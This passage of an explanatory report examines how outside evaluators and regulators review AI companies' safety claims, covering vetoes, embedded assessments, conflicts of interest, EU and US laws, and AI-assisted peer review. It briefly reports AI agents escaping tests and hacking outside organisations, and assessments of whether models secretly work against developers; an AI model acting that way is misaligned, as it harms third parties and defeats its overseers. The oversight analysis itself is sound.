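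The paper also recommends that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For example, if a company changes its safeguards, no one should keep relying on an old finding about them.

### Vetoes that nobody used

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with outside testers. One excerpt requires testers to get written approval before publishing anything, which gives OpenAI a publication veto, the right to stop a reviewer from publishing. The excerpt also defines an unreleased model's output, and anything testers discover by using the model, as confidential. The restriction is therefore tightest before release, when an unfavourable finding would be most useful. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

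When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look only for confidential information, and it says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

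Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its August 2026 report on misaligned models, but it removed nothing. Unused vetoes may still matter, because METR's verdicts so far have been fairly mild and have given companies little reason to object. An informal understanding is most likely to break down when a finding could prevent a release, and METR would then have only its contract to rely on.

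Even occasional vetoes would mislead the public. Suppose outsiders write 100 reviews, 20 of them unfavourable, and companies block half of those 20. Readers would see 10 unfavourable reviews out of 90, or 11% instead of 20%. Some reviewers would presumably also soften their criticism to avoid a veto, and nobody could count how many did.

METR and Redwood Research accepted restrictions when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, their two researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

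That review still led to improvements. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, although the reviewers had not checked the patches. Attackers could have used a full public report released before the repairs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before reviewers publish them. This is reasonable for security flaws if the contract limits the delay. Without a limit, a company could hold back publication until people had lost interest in the results.

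### Six METR researchers at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says the news agency had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

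Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a first-tier evaluator, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some details. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's. METR was the only third-tier evaluator when Anthropic announced the tiers.

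Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae, a news site, Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The six must also keep the work separate from the rest of METR. This makes leaks less likely, but it presumably also prevents them from asking most of their METR colleagues for a second opinion.

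Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is better than a veto because a company that hides a damaging fact for a poor reason risks a public complaint from its reviewer.

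Even narrow redactions can remove the evidence readers most need. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of what METR found most informative about how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Redacting details of a model's architecture may cause the same problem. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said they had warned the company that some new designs could make its models harder to understand or control. If they were right, a reviewer who can't see the architecture may miss one of the main reasons to worry.

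A right to comment on redactions also doesn't cover information that a company never put in its report. METR's May 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey responses. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

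### Can six people review a large company?

Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that this comparison worked against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expected six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the large volume of documents that employees receive. Another security specialist quoted there called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

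Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but how much this matters depends on what they are looking for. Suppose Anthropic has 100,000 relevant records and the team reads 2,000 chosen at random. If one record in every hundred shows a problem, the team will see about 20 examples. If the only sign is a single email, the team has a 2% chance of reading it.

Good reviewers follow up odd results and ask employees where to look, rather than picking records at random. If an employee remembers a relevant email, the size of the archive may hardly matter. A small team therefore depends heavily on whether staff are willing to talk. It can also make its limits clear by listing what it examined, and METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its work in its report.

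### Accenture and other ties

A month before the METR announcement, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

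Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. Since December 2025 the two have run a joint group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies, so a damning review could put customers off a product that Accenture helps to sell. When NPR asked about this, Anthropic did not reply and Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't mention the conflict of interest. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

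Anthropic's own October announcement lists independence among the things evaluators need, and mentions equity and financial dependence as problems. Accenture could fairly reply that it is big enough to afford losing a client and that Faculty's reviewers don't sell Claude, but Anthropic both chose and pays Accenture, and their joint business gives Accenture another reason to keep Anthropic happy. The auditors in Gujarat became more truthful when factories could no longer choose or pay them.

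OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline the money. It says payment never depends on the result of an assessment. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a paid assessor may still hope for another contract.

Unpaid reviewers also have ties to AI companies. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it takes no payment for this work but has received access to models and free use of them from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In a report cited by NPR, METR acknowledged that such benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

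Some ties between reviewers and AI companies are hard to avoid. NPR quotes an estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, and people learn to assess advanced models partly by working with those who build them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, thinks experts will probably have crossed paths with company staff during their careers. Disclosure at least lets readers take such ties into account. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends a waiting period before people move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. But a strict ban on past ties could leave only reviewers who don't know enough to find the faults.

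### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work with the company. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test AI models for dangerous behaviour, while Goodfire develops tools for studying what happens inside them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms:

| Organisation | What it examines | Main terms |
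|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential details |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement |
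| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for bad behaviour in trained models | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Problems that appear inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

The agreements differ so much that outsiders learn little from the label "embedded assessment". Apollo's work is the easiest to recognise as a review. Apollo will test four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, and each report will list the questions Apollo could not answer. OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

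Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter on-site review of whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. This could be valuable because METR repeatedly found that Anthropic's conclusions relied on tests that might miss such behaviour. But the restriction on internal models matters, since a company may use its most capable model for months before anyone else can.

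Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's role is closer to that of a technical contractor. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent assurance because its main audience is the company's researchers.

Earlier visits to OpenAI were much shorter. Two METR staff and another researcher investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days on site in total. That is at most 18 working days between them, while Apollo's six people will have about 24 months.

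### Altman's September promise

Critics mostly compared the agreements with the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff messages on Slack.

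Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the review team and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but some of the restrictions appear in the organisations' own announcements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Even if so, the access announced in November falls well short of the September promise, because an employee can usually also ask a colleague about something outside their own project.

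Even so, a narrow review can be substantive. Apollo will probably learn more about its four claims in four months than a team that tried to cover the whole company in the same time. The danger is that OpenAI, which helps choose the questions, could steer reviewers away from its weakest areas. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four claims is about whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That would have been useful to know after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked another company that summer.

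The limits on whom reviewers can interview are harder to defend. Suppose 100 employees know about a project and five of them know something is wrong. If a reviewer interviewed 20 of the 100 at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the five would be 68%. If managers picked the 20, the chance could be close to zero, even if they didn't intend to hide the problem, because they might choose people who are good at explaining the project.

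OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on Apollo's approved list, but if an employee who isn't on it contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some check like this is sensible, since employees can be wrong. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which would at least show them that a question remained open.

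### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected the three of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Security staff looked at their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with this person.

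OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni denied sharing any company intellectual property. Disappearing messages could be a sign of a leak or an ordinary privacy habit, and OpenAI did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge.

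In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three fired safety researchers warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking freely. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's reply that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers.

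The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, but all three criticised the November terms, which they thought would make it easy for the company to hide things. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

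Evidence that remaining staff are afraid comes mainly from the three researchers, who have a grievance. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people still at OpenAI had not commented, but they may have been afraid, may have agreed with the company or may not have known what had happened. Staff could become more cautious even if the dismissals were justified. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell what is safe to say to a reviewer, and under Apollo's terms some employees can't ask without OpenAI finding out.

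The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff. Reviewers could also publish how many employees they approached, how many agreed to talk and how many came forward on their own. If hardly anyone came forward at a company with thousands of staff, readers would know to give less weight to a reviewer finding no problems.

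## What must governments do with the safety documents AI companies produce?

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to write down how they handle severe risks. Developers can't refuse these requirements as they can refuse a private reviewer whose terms they dislike. None of the three laws requires a developer to get an official's approval before releasing a model, the way drug makers need FDA approval for new drugs. The laws contain far more rules about what companies must write than about what officials must read.

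### From the company to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules apply to models released since 2 August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026.

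A developer can show that it meets the extra duties by following the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company obeys the law, and a company that doesn't sign it must show compliance another way.

A company first notifies the Commission that a model is capable enough for the extra duties. It must finish its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework defines levels of risk, outlines the safeguards for each and estimates when the company's models will pass the highest level they have reached so far. The AI Office may get its copy up to five business days after the framework is finished, so a company that used all the time available would give officials about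 a week with its first framework before the release.

Most of the evidence is in a second document, the model report, which the AI Office must have by the time the model goes on the market, so it can arrive on release day. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version explains why the company considers the risk acceptable but can leave out the detailed test results. Officials may therefore have no chance to read the evidence before the public starts using the model.

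The full report would give that official a lot to examine. The company has to justify its decision to go ahead, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it ran and scored its tests. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If one output in ten shows a problem that the company overlooked, five samples have a 41% chance of including an example, and fifty would have a 99.5% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but an official has to read the first five with some care to know when more are worth requesting.

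The code also covers documents that go out of date, as Boeing's description of MCAS did. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument, it must update the report before offering the changed model. It must also send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. Each update lists the changes and the reasons for them, so returning readers can find what is new. These rules work only if the company recognises that a change matters.

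### When a company must bring in outsiders

Companies that sign the code also promise to have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip this assessment if it has shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The company has to justify either exception in its model report. If outsiders did take part, the report includes the company's reasons for choosing them and any reports they have made available.

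The code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free to reach its own conclusions. This doesn't clearly bar the company from paying the evaluator a fee, and having it as one client among hundreds hardly makes a firm dependent. But an official could reasonably ask whether Accenture, which has a joint business with Anthropic, would qualify.

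The first exception makes sense for minor updates. The company compares the new model with a reference model that it knows thoroughly. The new model must do no better on the relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially add to the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model must either predate the code or have been through a full risk assessment. Otherwise, a company could compare each model only with the previous one, and many small changes could add up to a large one.

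If the reference model is newer, the AI Office must also have received a report on it. But the office may not have read the report, so a weak assessment that nobody challenged could excuse later models from outside evaluation. The comparison is also weak if the benchmarks don't test the ability that has changed, because the new model will then look like the old one.

The second exception is harder to judge from the company's account alone. Evaluators are scarce, so a company might fail to find one despite trying in good faith, but it might also have offered only four days' access at short notice and been turned down. An official would need to know whom the company approached, when, and on what terms.

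The code also has rules for outside research after a model is released. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies should give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards. Companies promise not to retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith, and should normally let them publish within 30 business days. This gives evaluators a stronger right to publish than OpenAI's testing contracts did, but the research comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

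### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to fix problems and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), and interview company staff during an investigation, according to the Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). These powers go well beyond reading documents, and an official who used all of them could do a more thorough review than most of the private reviewers in the previous section.

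The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the Office to order corrections more often than it imposes large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

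The code sets deadlines for the companies that sign it but not for the AI Office. It also does not require officials to read the model reports.

Only some people outside the Office have a formal way to report a bad document. A model developer's staff and contractors can use an inbox to send reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer. The complaints form for the general public doesn't cover model developers' duties, so a scientist who spots a gap in a published safety framework can't use the form to report it. The scientist could still write to the Office, but the Office wouldn't have to treat the letter as a complaint.

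### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen says that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received safety questions and about 20 received copyright questions. Mondaq puts the number that received copyright questions at more than 30.

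The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Drawing up that list only required noticing that a document was missing, so the requests are evidence of a completeness check.

The safety requests covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. These are good subjects for a sceptical reader to pursue, but the Office could have chosen them without reading any model reports. It also sent the companies guidance on how to arrange an outside evaluation. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, thinks the Office had prepared well. He has seen its approach directly, but his business also benefits if developers take the requests seriously.

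Better evidence that regulators read the documents came in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations that summer. Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said the companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, relays Euronews' report that both companies then handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

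If that report is right, somebody at the Office read the documents closely enough to judge them insufficient. "Insufficient" could mean that pages were missing or that the explanation was unconvincing, and only the second would suggest a substantive review. The documents also followed a public scandal, which would make almost any regulator read carefully, so they are weak evidence of how the Office treats routine reports.

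It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies to companies' tests, during which both companies' agents escaped. The Act exempts research, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers such tests. The code asks companies to manage risks throughout development, including before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the Office may be able to examine what a company wrote about its testing but have little power over the testing itself.

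A request for information is an early step. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself, which would reveal far more than further letters. No public record shows how closely the Office has read the frameworks and model reports that companies have sent.

### Forty people in the safety unit

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that, before enforcement began, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, some of which promote AI research or its use in health care, which means much of the staff does other work. In July 2026 the Associated Press reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor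 AI companies.

Forty people are enough to read the companies' safety reports, so the number of staff is not a good excuse for leaving them unread. If each of the 10 companies that received safety questions sent four new model reports, two updates and one revised framework a year, there would be 70 documents to read. Forty people work about 8,800 days a year between them. If they spent a quarter of that time on these documents, each document would get about 31 days of staff time, many times the 19 hours that a patent examiner spends on an application.

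Checking the reports against what companies do would take many more people. Putting six people in each of the 10 companies, the number METR has at Anthropic, would take 60, more than the safety unit had when Virkkunen gave her figures. The unit also has to develop tests, write guidance and investigate incidents. Its expertise may also be uneven, since a cybersecurity expert is well placed to question a company's account of hacking risks but not its claims about viruses.

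The EU AI Office has struggled to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in autumn 2025 the Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. Applications took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Office hires only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance nationalities. At the time, it had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December.

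Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the AI Office's safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. The UK AI Security Institute, which can hire from most countries and pay more than the usual civil service rates, had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It had more people to examine models than the AI Office did, but less power to demand them because Britain had no equivalent law for it to enforce.

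Some of the gaps have since closed. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become lead scientific adviser and that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. The panel could supply knowledge that the staff lack. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel met on 23 November 2026, for the first time in person. Because the experts meet only occasionally, the staff have to notice a difficult question before the panel can help with it.

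### California's published frameworks

California relies more on the public to read safety documents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons.

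SB 53 also requires companies to publish a report whenever they release a new model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outsiders took part. Companies don't have to involve outsiders, only disclose whether they did. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

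Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries go to the state instead of the public, and they cover models that customers may not see for months, a period public model reports tend to miss. But a summary leaves out much of what a reviewer would need, and a company can write an accurate summary of a poor assessment.

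SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports of serious incidents that developers send it. It contains no similar requirement to review developers' frameworks or assess their quality. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. Enforcement therefore requires someone to compare the company's conduct with its promises, but only once there is reason to suspect a violation.

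A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, and it is trivial for the largest developers. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to produce internal records. Even so, the penalty is far smaller than the EU's.

Companies can use much of the same material to meet both sets of rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. A shared template would save effort and make frameworks easier to compare. It could also spread mistakes, as the oil companies' shared template did.

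Two other California measures from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the reviewers. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI developers and so give them some protection in court. AB 1405 began as a plan to require AI auditors to enrol with the state and to let people report an auditor's misconduct.

Both ideas have precedents that went badly. If developers could choose among certifying bodies, those bodies would have a reason to compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. A register of auditors makes it easier to trace bad ones, but it is useful only if somebody checks the work of the auditors on it. The US health department accepted an invented ethics board onto its register of such boards.

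### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties, as Governor Kathy Hochul's office described them in December 2025, are much like California's. Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for failing to report or making false statements is up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

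The act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish a report every year. SB 53 doesn't create a similar office. The New York office has no record yet, and how carefully it reads will depend on its staff and on how it interprets "assess".

| | EU, for companies that sign the code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
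| Main documents | Framework and model reports | Framework, model reports and summaries of internal risks | Information on safety protocols |
| Who receives them | AI Office | The public; the state gets the summaries of internal risks | The public |
| Needs official approval before release | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
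| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | Redacted frameworks and model reports | Published protocols and a yearly state report |

European officials get more information than Californian officials do, but the European public may see less than Californians. Under the code, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce severe risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. If an official doesn't read the full version, outside experts can't easily make up for it.

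Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an audit every year from 2028, carried out by independent auditors rather than the government. Because the audit is compulsory, at least one outsider will look at every covered company, including those that would never have volunteered. How much the audit achieves will depend on who chooses the auditor, whether anyone checks the results, and whether it covers soundness as well as compliance.

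The federal government has so far preferred promises to legal requirements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hired a lenient auditor or none would break a public promise but no law. It could still have some effect, because a company would find it awkward to explain why it skipped an audit it had promised.

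### Is it enough to file a document?

Filing without approval has advantages. AI companies release new models every few months, so a review as long as the 18 months that US nuclear regulators spent on TerraPower's reactor would outlast the model. Officials who had to approve every release would also face the same time pressure as hurried patent examiners and drug reviewers near their deadlines. Under a filing system, they can spend a month on a worrying report and an hour on a routine one.

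Government approval doesn't guarantee that anyone read a document carefully. US officials approved BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico even though it listed walruses, which don't live there, among the local wildlife. The approval mostly made the plan look as though somebody had checked it. If a company only has to file its safety document, without getting it approved, it can't tell a court or the public that the government agreed with it.

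Filing a document also commits the company to its contents. If a company tells the AI Office that it tests every new model for a certain danger, and an accident later reveals that it didn't, officials can hold the company to its own account without having to argue about what it should have done. Executives who know this may check the account more carefully before they send it, even if they suspect that nobody will read it that year.

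Fines must be large enough to deter companies from breaking their safety promises. Suppose a company could save €100 million by skipping a promised safeguard and faced a maximum EU fine of €1.2 billion. Skipping it would lose the company money on average if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum exceeded about 8%. In California, a single violation would cost the company $1 million even if it were certain to be caught. EU fines would also be a weaker deterrent if regulators imposed less than the maximum.

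Enforceable promises also give companies a reason to promise less. If breaking a framework is illegal but writing a vague one is not, a cautious lawyer will change "we will test every model for this" to "we will consider appropriate tests". The EU code guards against this better than SB 53 does, because it details what a model report must contain and requires frameworks to suit the risks. But this protection works only if someone at the AI Office reads the vague sentence and objects to it.

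Enforcement after a disaster is least useful for the dangers these documents mainly address, because a fine can discourage other companies from neglecting their safeguards but can't undo a catastrophe. In Gujarat, even the regulator's power to shut down plants did little to make audit reports accurate while it barely read them.

Filing is a reasonable substitute for approval only if officials read the documents soon after they arrive and companies can tell that officials are reading them. The AI Office could show that it reads model reports, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many it received each year, how many it questioned and how many the companies then changed. California and New York could publish the same figures for the frameworks that companies post on their websites.

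## Do AI tools make reviewers more thorough?

AI tools might help a small office, such as the EU's safety unit, review more documents. A tool can comment on a human's review, look for faults in the document, or write the review instead of the human. Most of the evidence comes from scientific papers, and some of it measures how reviews read rather than how many faults reviewers find.

### Comments on 19,000 reviews

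The largest experiment took place at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes how about half of the 44,831 reviews for the 2025 conference were randomly chosen to receive private comments from an AI system. The system used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and commented about an hour after a reviewer submitted. Its comments suggested making vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages that might already answer the reviewer's questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments, which the papers' authors never saw.

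Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments and 9.4% of those in the control group. Revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Authors wrote slightly longer replies to reviewers in the group chosen for comments. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in that group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To judge quality, two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision without knowing which version was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the comparison covered only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who received comments did not change their reviews. Thakkar and colleagues also cite research in which a review's length swayed the people judging it, so the two researchers may have preferred the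 revised versions partly because they were longer.

The system was designed to improve points that the reviewer had already made, not to find new faults. In one example, a reviewer complained that a paper covered only image classification. The AI suggested two questions to ask the authors about other visual tasks, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. The authors got a more useful review, but the reviewer could have made the change without looking at the paper again. The experiment is good evidence that AI comments can improve the text of a review, but it didn't measure whether reviewers caught more faults.

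### Tools that look for faults

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten AI models on 91 real errors in research papers, all of which the papers' authors had admitted. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the faults it reported matched a known error.

Newer models have done much better on tests with planted errors. The table starts with the test by Son and colleagues, followed by *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), *To Err Is Human* (2025), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), and two rows from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026).

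| Faults in the test | Model or tool | Share found | False alarms, as a share of faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 admitted errors, several sciences | o3 | 21% | 94% |
| 713 planted errors, machine learning | GPT 5 | 39% | Not comparable (up to ten guesses per paper) |
| 90 planted errors, AI papers | AI Correctness Checker | 60% | 17% |
| 100 planted errors, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |
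| 177 planted errors, astrophysics | GPT-5.5 | 61% | 3% |
| 180 planted errors, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% | 13% |

Better models explain only part of the improvement, because some tests were harder than others. Xi and colleagues, for example, used models to plant errors and discarded any error that the same model could then find. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, all of which did worse than GPT 5. The differences in difficulty also make it unsafe to compare these results with the roughly 30% of major errors that human reviewers found for the *BMJ*.

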